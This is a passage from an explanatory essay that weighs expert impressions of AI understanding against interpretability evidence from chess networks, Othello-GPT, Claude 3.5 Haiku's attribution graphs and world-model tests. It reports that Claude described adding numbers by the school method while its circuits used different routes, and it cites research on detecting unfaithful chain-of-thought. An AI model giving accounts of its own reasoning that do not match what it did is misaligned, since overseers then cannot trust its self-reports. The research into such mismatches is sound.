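In one puzzle, the natural move is to develop a bishop to e3. AlphaZero first plays the bishop to g5, which provokes Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreats to e3. The pawn's advance weakens Black's king enough for White to sacrifice the queen several moves later and get a better position. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice loses. A grandmaster who had chosen the natural move called AlphaZero's idea "clever" after seeing its analysis.

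Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's analysis of those puzzles, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle belonged to.

| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

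Together they went from solving 13 of 52 positions to solving 24 of 51, where "solving" means choosing AlphaZero's move. Of the 13 concepts, they improved on eight, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

The study had no comparison group that practised on equally strange but unrelated puzzles. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may only have learned to look for odd moves, but argue that players at this level do so anyway. The artificial student's training gives some reason for doubt, because puzzles on a single concept also improved its play in randomly chosen positions. Some of what the puzzles taught was therefore not specific to the concept.

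The result is still better evidence than praise, because the grandmasters had to predict moves they hadn't seen. It shows that people can learn to anticipate AlphaZero's choices, though perhaps for different reasons than the network's. Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't clear what the puzzles for one concept have in common, so they can't check whether a grandmaster and the network picked a move for the same reason.

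### Look-ahead in Leela's policy network

People often describe a chess program's policy network as the intuitive part and its search as the part that calculates. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested whether that division holds by studying Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero's design, with its search removed. The policy network picks a move in a single pass through 15 layers and still reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess website Lichess.

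The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles and discarded any that a weaker network could solve or that the chess network Leela got wrong, which left about 22,500. In one of them, White gives up a knight on g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then checkmates on h4. Leela keeps a separate set of numbers for each square of the board. If it looks ahead, the numbers for h4 should affect its first move, even though nothing happens on h4 until White's second move.

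To test this, Jenner and colleagues changed one detail of each position, such as adding or removing a piece, so that Leela's preferred move changed but the weaker network's output hardly did. They then ran Leela on the original position, but replaced the numbers for a single square with those from the altered position. Doing this in the tenth layer for the square of the player's second move lowered the log odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from that square, the first move's square and the altered square, the most influential square in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

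They also found a connection that often carries information from the second move's square back to the first move's. It is one of about 1.5 million such connections in the network. Cutting it lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, enough to reduce a 50% probability to at most 18%.

Finally, a simple probe read the square of the player's second move with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached 15% on an untrained copy of the network. Guessing among 64 squares would give about 2%, so the probe learned something by itself, but most of its accuracy came from what Leela had learned.

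This is strong evidence that the network calculates in some positions. But Jenner and colleagues chose difficult puzzles that Leela had solved, and they didn't show how the whole calculation works or whether Leela compares several lines. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the work and found that Leela can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line. How far ahead it looks varies greatly with the position.

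An expert who watches Leela's network miss a checkmate in two moves may wrongly conclude that it didn't see the mate. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move that Leela would have chosen if it had stopped at each layer. They found 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer had the right move but the final output did not. Jenner's tests gave similar results on these puzzles, so the look-ahead was still working. In 97% of them, the network's estimate of its side's chances was higher after the correct move than after the one it chose.

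The moves Leela missed were mostly sacrifices, and it usually played quiet moves instead. When Sandmann and colleagues altered its internal states to weaken a preference for safe play in the late layers, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had missed. An expert who saw only Leela's original answers would have been right to judge its play on these puzzles bad, but wrong to conclude that it did not represent the winning move internally.

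The finding also makes it harder to describe these programs as bold. Nobody has run the same test on AlphaZero, but its sacrifices may depend a good deal on its search, which can try out a risky move that the network alone would reject.

### An Othello network's picture of the board

AlphaZero and Leela receive the position as input. Othello-GPT, a small network built like a language model, receives only a list of moves and has to predict legal next moves. In Othello, players place discs on an eight-by-eight board, and a move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. A single move can therefore change the colour of discs on other squares, and the list doesn't record those changes.

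Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) found in *Emergent World Representations* that probes could classify each square as black, white or empty with high accuracy. But only fairly complex probes worked, so one could object that the probes were reconstructing the board themselves.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, solved the problem by changing the labels. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white. The same internal signal therefore means black on one turn and white on the next, so a simple probe for black fails. Simple probes succeeded with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty". The first ones had failed because they used the labels a human spectator would use, so a failed probe is weak evidence that a network lacks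 a concept.

When both teams changed the internal record of a square, the network predicted moves that would be legal on the altered board. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) treats this as confirmation that the record helps to cause the predictions. By the definition used here, the network has structural understanding, but only of an Othello board.

Later studies support the finding with different kinds of evidence. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) criticises the earlier probing methods and compares the internal representations of seven families of language model trained on Othello. Similar representations suggest that the models learned similar things, but not that they use what they learned. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a simple probe can read the board even from a network with a single layer. Being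 able to read the board from a network is therefore not evidence of long or elaborate reasoning.

More recent work has also found many local rules in the same network. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) looks for individual units that respond to particular patterns on the board. One such rule might be that a move to a certain empty square is legal if the square to its left holds an opponent's piece and the next one along holds the player's own. These rules are compatible with the board representation, since the network can first update its record of the board and then apply the rules to it.

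Separate rules for separate squares do make an Othello network's understanding less like a person's. Someone who learns Othello learns one rule about trapping discs and applies it on every square, in all eight directions. A network could play almost perfectly with many separate rules and still fail on a rare pattern that none of them covers, much as KataGo failed to detect that its ring of stones was about to be captured.

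### How the impressions fared

The table compares what strong players said about AlphaZero with evidence from inside game-playing networks. Some of that evidence comes from Leela, a network closely related to AlphaZero.

| Impression | Evidence from inside | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It puts active pieces ahead of material (Kasparov, Sadler) | Mobility gains weight in its judgement, and Stockfish's material score fades from later layers | Partly borne out |
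| It learned material first and king safety later (Kramnik) | Its own estimates of who will win show the same order | Borne out |
| It learned tactics before positional play (Kramnik) | None. Rating gains in play were slightly larger in sharp openings | Barely supported |
| Its style reflects the truth (Kasparov) | Equally trained copies strongly prefer different moves of about equal value | Wrong as an explanation of its style |
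| It excels through intuition, not calculation (Sadler's description, taken literally) | Leela's policy network calculates future moves in hard puzzles | Too simple |
| It has superior understanding (Kasparov) | Human concepts are readable, and nudging some of them changes its moves | Supported in the structural sense only |
| It plays with a human sense of purpose (Sadler) | No study here looked for a goal that lasts from move to move | Untested |
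| Its style is like Kasparov's own (Kasparov) | No study here compared its internal states with how Kasparov chose his moves | Untested |

Sadler's impression of purpose may have a simpler explanation. If the same network evaluates every position, it will favour the same kinds of advantage throughout a game, so its moves will seem to follow a plan even if it stores none. Researchers could test this by looking for an internal state that persists over several moves, changing it, and checking whether the later moves follow a different plan.

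None of these studies examined the networks that AlphaGo used in Seoul in 2016. Unlike AlphaZero's, those networks first learned from human games, and results from chess and Othello may not carry over to Go. Schut and colleagues present move 37 as a prominent example of knowledge that only a machine had, but the concepts they extracted and taught all came from chess. Any claim about what AlphaGo's networks represented when they favoured that move is therefore an inference from related systems.

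## Compare impressions with the inside of language models

Researchers who look inside a language model have no ready-made list of concepts like the one McGrath and colleagues used with AlphaZero. They have to find the patterns of activity the model uses and then work out what each one stands for.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces individual answers by Claude 3.5 Haiku from the words of the question to the word that the model produced. The researchers work at Anthropic, which released Claude 3.5 Haiku as a small commercial model in October 2024. It is far weaker than the systems that proved theorems in 2026, so these results are only indirect evidence about current models.

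### How an attribution graph works

A single neuron in a language model often responds to many unrelated things, probably in part because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons. Lindsey and colleagues therefore built a more readable model to stand in for the original. The companion paper *Circuit Tracing* explains how they replaced the layers of neurons with a cross-layer transcoder, which they trained to give approximately the same outputs. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million units, called features, and only a small share are active at any moment. The researchers label a feature by looking at the passages of text that activate it. One feature might respond to mentions of Texas, and another to words that rhyme with "it".

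For a given prompt, the researchers then draw an attribution graph. Each active feature is a point in the graph, and each arrow shows how much one feature contributes to another. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) gives the strength of an arrow as

a × w

Here a is the activity of the feature at the arrow's tail, and w is the effect of one unit of that activity on the feature at the head. In an invented example, a Texas feature with an activity of 4 and a w of 0.5 adds 2 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin", while a Dallas feature with an activity of 6 and a w of 0.1 adds only 0.6.

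The replacement model doesn't match the original exactly, so the researchers add correction terms that nobody can interpret. They also copy the original model's attention pattern, which determines how information moves between words, without explaining it. They delete the weakest points and arrows, and they group features with related meanings by hand. *ADAG* (2026) automates the grouping and uses a language model to describe the groups, so a researcher's hopes should influence the picture less.

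An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, Lindsey and colleagues turned groups of features up or down in Claude itself and checked whether the answer changed as the graph predicted. They chose the labels and groups before they measured the effects, so they couldn't adjust their interpretation to fit the results.

### Two steps to Austin

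Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the phrase "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A user can't tell from this whether the model worked out the state first or its training data included a similar sentence. A graph of the model's internal computation shows both possibilities. In one route, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". A shortcut also leads directly from Dallas to Austin.

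When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, Claude named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features that prepare the model to name a capital, it gave answers that weren't capitals. In the most telling test, they replaced the Texas features in the Dallas question with the California features from the same question about Oakland, and Claude answered "Sacramento". If the model had merely stored a sentence about Dallas, there would be no reason to expect that answer, because the question still mentioned Dallas.

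The same method can show whether a concept depends on the words that express it. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Many of the same features were active in all three languages, along with others that represented the language of the prompt. The researchers then replaced the features that represent a request for an opposite with features from an English prompt that represent a request for a synonym. Claude gave a suitable synonym in each language, although the researchers had to raise the new features to six times their usual activity. If Claude had learned only which French words tend to follow which, features taken from an English prompt should not have produced a French synonym.

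### A rhyme chosen before its line

A language model produces its text one token at a time, so one might assume that it improvises a poem and looks for a rhyme when it reaches the end of a line. Lindsey and colleagues expected to find this too. They gave Claude a first line about someone who sees a carrot and has to "grab it", and Claude continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph suggests that it got there in four steps:

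1. At the end of the first line, features for the sound of "it" become active.
2. At the line break, before the second line begins, these activate features for two possible last words, "rabbit" and "habit".
3. The "rabbit" features influence the words in between, such as "like", which prepares for a comparison.
4. At the end of the line, the same features promote the word "rabbit".

When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, Claude wrote a different middle for the line, to lead up to "habit". They also added features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, and in 70% of cases Claude ended its line with the new word. One poem, about boxes of books, continued with "Shelves lined with stories, vibrant and green". In the rabbit poem, a similar change had an effect only when made at the line break, where the plan appeared in the graph.

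The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Perhaps Claude doesn't always plan, or the transcoder has no feature for some of the words. The plan also covers fewer than a dozen words, which is far from planning a novel or a proof. But an expert who says that such a model "only picks the next word" is describing its output, and the calculation behind that word can take account of a word that comes several words later.

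### Adding 36 and 59

People learn at school to add 36 and 59 by adding 6 and 9, writing down 5, carrying 1, and then adding the tens. Claude 3.5 Haiku gets 95 by two routes that run at the same time. In the approximate route, features that respond to a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. The other route finds only the exact last digit. It detects that one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and activates a feature for sums that end in 5.

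The model needs both routes to determine the answer. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is 3 away, while 85 is 7 away. Consecutive numbers with the same last digit are 10 apart, so the model can find the right answer without carrying a one as long as its estimate is off by less than 5.

Lindsey and colleagues then asked Claude how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. But the graph for this conversation contained the same approximate and exact routes as before. Nothing in training forced Claude's description of addition to match its method. The researchers say it learned the description from texts in which people explain their sums, and the method through the adjustments that training made to its internal numbers.

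This is a serious problem for an expert who interviews a model about its reasoning, because we would expect a humanlike explanation both from a model that reasons like a person and from one that was trained on many explanations by people. But when a model writes out its steps before answering, those steps become part of its input and can affect the answer. Researchers have to check whether they do, and *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* applies circuit tracing to sentences of written reasoning for this purpose.

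Claude also uses its unusual method outside written sums. The feature for adding a 6 to a 9 became active in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year next. The journal's volumes count from 1959, and 36 + 1959 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for adding a 9 to a 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. The reference contains no plus sign, so the model must have somehow connected the journal's numbering to addition, which a stored list of sums would not do by itself.

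### Arithmetic by many small rules

Other language models add and subtract in an even less orderly way. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four open models, including two sizes of Meta's Llama 3, and examined individual neurons instead of a replacement model. In their main example, 226 − 68, one neuron activates because the answer is between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to other properties, such as the first number being even.

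Suppose, for example, that one neuron raises the scores of numbers from 150 to 180 and another raises the scores of numbers that end in 8. Only 158, 168 and 178 satisfy both rules, and one more rule, perhaps a narrower range, could pick out the answer, 158. Each neuron adds a little to the scores, and the model outputs the number with the highest total. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", which is neither a general procedure nor a memorised table.

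To test the idea, they took one type of rule at a time, switched off all the neurons that implemented it, and measured accuracy on problems to which the rule applied. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, and it fell less on other problems. They could sort 91% of the most important neurons into types of rule that a person can recognise. The model's mistakes are also consistent with this account. Problems it got wrong had, on average, more relevant neurons than those it got right, but these neurons gave the correct answer too little support. Column subtraction never fails in that way, because it doesn't combine support from many separate rules.

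These models read each number up to a limit (1,000 for the smaller Llama) as a single token, so they don't receive the separate digits that the school method needs. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that models that read digits one by one might work differently. They also studied only answers that the model gives immediately, without written steps or a calculator.

### Good routes from a bad map

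Nikankin's team and Lindsey's team both looked inside the models. Other researchers infer from a model's behaviour what it has learned, and they have to choose carefully which behaviour to test. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, illustrate this with a variant of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. On a board 1,000 rows high, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, even though it keeps no record of the board.

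Vafa and colleagues therefore designed two stricter tests. The first checks whether a model allows the same continuations after two sequences of moves that lead to the same situation, and the second checks whether it allows different continuations after sequences that lead to different situations. They tested networks trained on turn-by-turn directions between the start and end points of taxi rides in Manhattan. One network learned from the shortest routes, one from routes that were shortest under varying traffic, and one from random routes.

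| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Treats two routes to the same place alike (1 is perfect) | Tells different places apart (1 is perfect) | Valid routes when 10% of turns are random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | almost 100% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Shortest in varying traffic | almost 100% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 3% |
| Random wanderings | almost 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |

The network trained on the shortest routes found the true shortest path for 97% of journeys it had never seen, as long as there were no detours. A passenger would have concluded that it knew the city. A simple probe could read the car's current position from the network's internal states in 91% of cases, compared with 10% for an untrained network. But the share of its routes that were valid fell from 99% to 69% when just one turn in a hundred was a detour.

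The team also tried to draw the map implied by each network's directions. These maps contained streets that pointed in impossible directions and would need flyovers to cross other streets. Occasional errors can't explain this, because adding errors at the same rate to correct directions produced a map much closer to the real one.

The score for treating two routes alike may be too harsh. It counts a turn as allowed only if the network gives it a probability above 1%, so two routes could fail because of a tiny difference near that threshold. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) criticizes such thresholds as too sensitive and proposes a test without them. But the detour results don't depend on the threshold, and they confirm the main finding for two of the three networks. The third network is an important exception, because its training routes wandered at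 random through streets and turns that an efficient driver would avoid. It seems to have learned much more of the real layout as a result.

Chatbots of the time had a similar weakness. Vafa and colleagues gave them puzzles about how three people were seated. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues settled the whole arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often gave different answers for each set about which further clues were possible. It scored only 0.21 for treating such sets alike.

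### Orbits without gravity

*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports that a transformer, the type of network behind language models, can learn Newtonian mechanics from the paths of planets if its designers build in a few simple preferences. These include treating neighbouring positions as similar and relying on the recent past. The preferences contain little information about gravity, but the networks failed to learn it without them.

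The paper responds to an experiment in which a transformer had no such help. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained it on ten million simulated solar systems, and it learned to predict the planets' positions almost perfectly. Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits very accurately from their geometry, but only Isaac Newton's laws explained them and applied to other problems. To find out whether the network was closer to Kepler or to Newton, the team trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet. A network that already represented masses and distances in a usable way should have found this easy, since Newton's law needs nothing else:

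F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

The network predicted the forces poorly. The team then searched for the formula that best described its predictions in each of five samples of solar systems, and got a different one each time. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't involve the distance. When they applied the same procedure to a model that had the true masses, positions and velocities, they recovered Newton's law every time.

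Like the taxi experiment, this one infers structure from behaviour, so the network could have stored the relevant quantities in a form that brief retraining couldn't exploit. But it clearly couldn't apply the law to a closely related task, even though its predictions were almost perfect. According to the 2026 paper, this failure is not a permanent limit of transformers. What a network learns from prediction depends on its design and data as well as on how well it predicts.

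### Defining a concept and misusing it

Examiners assume that a student who can define a concept can usually apply it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why this works for people, who misunderstand things in a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions can expose the mistake. An exam designed for people is therefore valid for a machine only if the machine can misunderstand things in the same ways people do.

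The team tested this on seven language models and 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. Even after defining a concept correctly, they failed 40% of the time on each of two tasks, producing an example and editing one. They misjudged whether a given example fitted the concept in about 28% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. In one case, GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that didn't follow it, and then correctly said that they didn't rhyme.

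Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that the models lack a coherent grasp of these concepts. They looked only at outputs, so they can't say which internal process failed. They also didn't test people on the same tasks. They relied on their own judgement that no human who understood the concepts would make such mistakes, but some people who can define a Shakespearean sonnet would struggle to write one.

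The results varied widely between models. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases when judging examples it had produced. OpenAI's o3-mini did so in fewer than 2%, although it did badly on another of the team's automatic tests. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so these error rates shouldn't be applied to the models of late 2026. The argument about examinations doesn't depend on the rates, because a teacher's experience of what a good definition indicates comes entirely from people.

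### How far to trust the instruments

Looking inside a model doesn't guarantee a correct explanation. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published successful cases, and even in those the graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model did. In the example about opposites, an essential step from "small" to "large" depends on attention, which the graphs take as given and so don't show.

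This limits conclusions about the model as a whole, but it doesn't weaken the individual results. Changing one group of features switched the model's answer from Austin to Sacramento, which shows that the model has a mechanism that uses the state, even if most of its other mechanisms remain unknown. It doesn't show how often the model reasons this way. One good counterexample is enough to refute a claim that language models never do something, but the published graphs aren't the fair sample of cases needed to support a claim about what they usually do.

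In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues reported that sparse autoencoders, a close relative of transcoders, can find interpretable features even in networks with random weights. A random network has learned nothing, so a convincing label for a feature is poor evidence that training put a concept there. One likely reason is that a scrambled copy of the input still contains its information, which also complicates probes.

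Researchers can guard against this by using untrained networks for comparison, as in the chess and taxi studies. They can also change a feature inside the model and check whether its answers change as predicted. Changing a "Texas" feature in a random network would not reliably switch its answer from one state capital to another, because the network hasn't learned any capitals. So the labels deserve much less trust than the changes in Claude's answers.

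Interventions can also mislead. Lindsey and colleagues hold part of the network fixed, so some of the internal effects are guaranteed to agree with the graph. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output, which could disagree with it. Large interventions, such as the sixfold increase for synonyms, also risk creating the unnatural internal states that researchers encountered in chess networks.

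Two different explanations can fit the same behaviour. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in a small artificial network whose workings the researchers already knew. A transcoder used to explain the network gave the right outputs, but it represented a calculation of several successive steps as a sum of single steps. This happened because of a common training penalty that favours explanations with few active features. The paper also gives preliminary evidence from real language models, where different kinds of transcoder sometimes led to sharply different explanations of the same behaviour.

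This error makes a chain of reasoning look like a set of shortcuts, so it can't easily explain why the graph for Dallas contains an intermediate step through Texas. It does cast some doubt on the shortcut that seemed to run alongside that step. It might also make a carrying procedure look like parallel routes, which would weaken the addition result. But Nikankin and colleagues found separate rules working in parallel in different models, without using a transcoder, and confirmed them by switching neurons off. Agreement between methods with different weaknesses is stronger evidence here than another graph of the same kind.

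### Grading understanding by its mechanism

Beckmann and Queloz propose a way to use such findings without deciding whether a language model as a whole understands. They treat understanding as a grasp of connections and grade the mechanism that handles a particular task by what it connects.

| Grade | What the mechanism connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Different appearances of the same thing | A feature for eyes that responds to the word in several languages, to the dots in a typed smiley and to code that draws eyes |
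| State of the world | Separate things, through facts | The link from Michael Jordan to basketball, or an Othello network's record of the board |
| Principled | Many facts, through one rule | A small network that adds numbers on a circle |

The example of principled understanding comes from a network that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained to add with wraparound at 113, much as a clock wraps around at 12. For 55 + 71, the ordinary sum is 126, so the answer is 126 − 113 = 13. The network first memorised its training examples and failed on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, it began to get almost all the new ones right as well. When the researchers examined it, they found that it had learned to treat numbers as angles. For each possible answer c, it computes in effect a score

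cos(2π × k × (a + b − c) / 113)

and adds up the scores for five values of k. For c = 13, the bracket is 113, which is a whole number of turns, so the cosine is 1 for every k. With k = 1, the wrong answer 14 scores 0.998, which is almost as good. With a k of 40, though, it scores about −0.61. Only the right answer gets the top score for every k.

This network has replaced thousands of separate facts with one method. By Beckmann and Queloz's standard, that is a clear but very narrow case of understanding. The network learned to add only with wraparound at 113, while a person who grasped the principle could also do it at 114.

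Large language models contain what Beckmann and Queloz call a "motley mix" of mechanisms, and cruder ones can override a good one. For example, researchers found a circuit in one model that correctly follows the form of a logical argument. But when the premises are absurd, such as "all apples are vegetations", other mechanisms that respond to the content can override it, and the model is less likely to accept a valid conclusion. In another experiment, researchers removed the parts of a model that matter only for a few specific inputs. The model largely lost its ability to recite texts word for word, but kept most of its ability to reason logically.

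The proposed grades are more practical than a general verdict, because each grade applies to one mechanism and one task, and later experiments can overturn it. But a grade for addition doesn't carry over to law or medicine. Someone who agrees with Searle would also reject the whole scale, because it grades only internal structure.

One of the authors' judgements is out of date. They thought that models had difficulty discovering a new rule while solving a problem, and cited the ARC puzzles, which require this. In November 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the puzzles, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8% on the second version. The score shows that the model can solve these puzzles, but it doesn't show which grade of mechanism solved them.

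### What happens to the experts' claims

Evidence from inside the models counts most against the view that they work only with surface statistics. If Claude 3.5 Haiku had learned only which words tend to follow which, replacing its internal state for Texas with one for California should not have made it produce the capital of California, and its plan for the end of a line should not have affected the words in the middle. People who call chatbots autocomplete are right that the training objective is prediction, but they can't infer from that what the network learned in order to predict.

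The evidence from Claude supports a weak form of Hinton and Sutskever's argument that good prediction requires understanding, namely that learning to predict text can produce structural understanding. The Manhattan and orbit networks are evidence against Hinton's stronger claim that understanding is the only way to predict well, because they predicted very accurately without a coherent map or a law of gravity. His defenders could reply that these networks learned from very narrow data, and that human writing is more like the random wanderings, which taught a network much more about the city. That's plausible, but it attributes understanding to the variety of the data rather than the accuracy of the predictions.

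Claude's method of addition also counts against the idea that the models reason as people do, and Hinton's remark that people understand language in much the same way. Mental arithmetic is only one task, and people use estimates and shortcuts too. But Claude's explanation of how it had added the numbers was wrong, because it described the method taught in school. An impression of humanlike reasoning is therefore much weaker evidence if it came from a model's explanations.

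The findings most strongly support Mitchell and Krakauer's suspicion that machines might have forms of understanding unlike ours. Parallel routes to a sum, arithmetic by vote, and correct definitions followed by strange mistakes all fit it. LeCun's phrase "a shallow understanding" also fits some of these findings, though planning a rhyme and using the same concepts in three languages go deeper than he suggested. Nikankin and colleagues found that the models they studied had no general procedure for arithmetic, which supports Marcus's claim about multiplication, but only for answers given without written steps by models of that generation.

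These experiments barely affect Bender and Koller's thesis, which doesn't cover chatbots such as Claude because they learn from more than form. The Manhattan networks did learn from form alone, and the one trained on random wanderings learned enough of the layout to handle detours. It is a real case of the map reconstructed from letters, but it doesn't settle whether such a map counts as understanding. Chomsky and his co-authors complain that such systems predict without explaining, and the orbit network is a good example. The 2026 result suggests that this is a fault of particular networks rather than of the whole approach. None of these experiments tested their claim about impossible languages.

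These studies examined older language models and small networks, not the systems that proved the Unique Games Conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis, so they also give no reason to trust the mathematicians' judgements more or less.

These findings provide little evidence for or against claims that models are conscious. Lindsey and colleagues did find simple circuits that track whether the model knows something, a kind of self-monitoring, but no experiment connects such a circuit to experience. The addition example does weaken one kind of evidence offered for machine consciousness, a model's statements about itself. Claude described a procedure it had not followed, in the words people use when they have followed it. LaMDA could have produced the description of its feelings that it gave Lemoine in the same way, whether or not it had any.

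## Turn impressions into a weight of evidence

Logs and interventions exist for only a few machines and a few tasks. In every other case, an outsider who hears an expert say that a machine understands something must decide from the expert's word alone how much to change their own belief. The likelihood ratio quantifies that change.

### Setting the ratio for one expert

To set the ratio, estimate how often machines with the claimed property would convince an expert of this kind, and how often similar machines without it would. The second rate matters most, and four questions help with it:

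1. Has anyone measured how often such experts get this impression when the property is absent?
2. Does the claim concern the machine's outputs or its inner workings?
3. Did the expert see anything besides outputs?
4. Did the expert say in advance what would change their mind?

The answers to the first three suggest a starting value.

| The expert's claim | What the expert had to go on | Starting ratio |
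|---|---|---|
| The moves or answers are good | Outputs in the expert's own field | 10 or more |
| A person (or a machine) produced this | Outputs, with little feedback on past guesses | 1 to 3 |
| A person (or a machine) produced this | Outputs, after long practice with feedback | 10 to 20 |
| The machine represents the subject and uses what it represents | Outputs only | 1 to 2 |
| The machine represents the subject and uses what it represents | Logs or interventions for the task in question | 5 to 20 |
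| The machine is conscious | Anything | About 1 |

Only the second and third rows use measured rates, which come from the experiments with chess players and with readers of AI-written text. The rest are rough judgements, and anyone with better data should replace them. The last row is 1 because nobody can measure either rate for consciousness.

The answer to the fourth question can lower the ratio or lead to new evidence. If an expert would stay convinced whatever the machine did next, the conviction is equally likely whether or not the machine has the property, so its ratio is 1. An expert who says "I'll withdraw this if it fails on longer sums" has offered a test. The offer deserves only a little credit, but the test result is new evidence and should get its own ratio.

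An expert's confidence should not add weight to their impression. In their survey, Michael and colleagues asked language researchers to predict their colleagues' answers and say how confident they were in those predictions. Researchers who were completely confident were off by 20.9 percentage points on average, compared with 18.5 for those who were slightly confident.

### What experiments on chess cheating add

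Researchers can measure a kind of suspicion closely related to Kasparov's in 1997. David Smerdon, a grandmaster and economist, studied how well players can tell when an opponent is secretly getting moves from an engine. Pedro Pinhata reports the results in *People Overestimate Their Ability To Catch Cheaters*, and von Hippel describes the design in *The Intricacies of Detecting Chess Cheaters*.

Eight players met in an online tournament of 56 games. Before each round, the researchers told some of them that they would receive engine moves at critical moments. Afterwards the players could accuse their opponents of receiving this help, gaining a point if they were right and losing one if they were wrong. They were right 69% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The ratio of right to wrong was therefore 69/31, or about 2.2.

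The researchers then showed thousands of other chess players games from the tournament, with a balanced mix of honest and dishonest play. About 54% of the verdicts were correct. If players mistook honest play for dishonest as often as the reverse, the ratio is 54/46, or 1.2. Players with more than ten years' experience reached 58%, a ratio of 1.4. Fabiano Caruana, one of the world's best players, got three games out of seven right. Forty-five people got all seven right, but if 10,000 people had tossed coins, about 78 would have done so.

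In the tournament, the best predictor of an accusation was how many blunders the accuser had made. The number of engine moves the opponent had used made no difference. Smerdon suspects that people look for someone else to blame when they play badly. Whatever the reason, an accusation that depends on the accuser's mistakes is poor evidence about the opponent.

A ratio can also fall below 1, in which case the impression is evidence against what the judge concluded. Judges in the Turing test mistook GPT-4.5 for the person 73% of the time, so their verdict of "human" had a ratio of 27/73, about 0.4. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which judges picked as the person 56% of the time, the ratio was about 0.8. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* also reports that the programs did much worse without instructions to adopt a persona, so the ratio depends on the instructions, the model,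 and the judge.

### When several experts agree

The philosopher Alvin Goldman worked out when a second opinion adds anything. Let H be the claim, X the event that one expert believes it and Y the event that another does. In Goldman (2001), *Experts*, the ratio for the two together comes to

P(X given H) / P(X given not-H) × P(Y given X and H) / P(Y given X and not-H)

The first fraction is the ratio for the first expert alone. The second compares how likely Y is to agree with X when X is right with how likely Y is to agree when X is wrong. If a commentator agrees with a famous colleague 80% of the time in either case, the second fraction is 0.8/0.8, or 1, and the agreement adds no evidence. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". Even a thousand followers who agree with a guru in this way add no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion.

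Experts can also make the same mistakes without copying each other. *Combining Overlapping Information* (Clemen, 1987) studies experts whose opinions are dependent because they share information. Professionals who watch the same move on the same broadcast share information in this way, and so do researchers who saw the same demonstration. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* finds that correlation between the cues available to judges is central to how strongly their opinions correlate.

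A formula shows how quickly this reduces the value of numbers. Suppose that n experts estimate the same quantity, and that the errors of any two of them have a correlation of r, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that they rise and fall together exactly. If s² is the variance of one expert's error (the average squared error), the variance of the error in their average estimate is

s² × (1 + (n − 1) × r) / n

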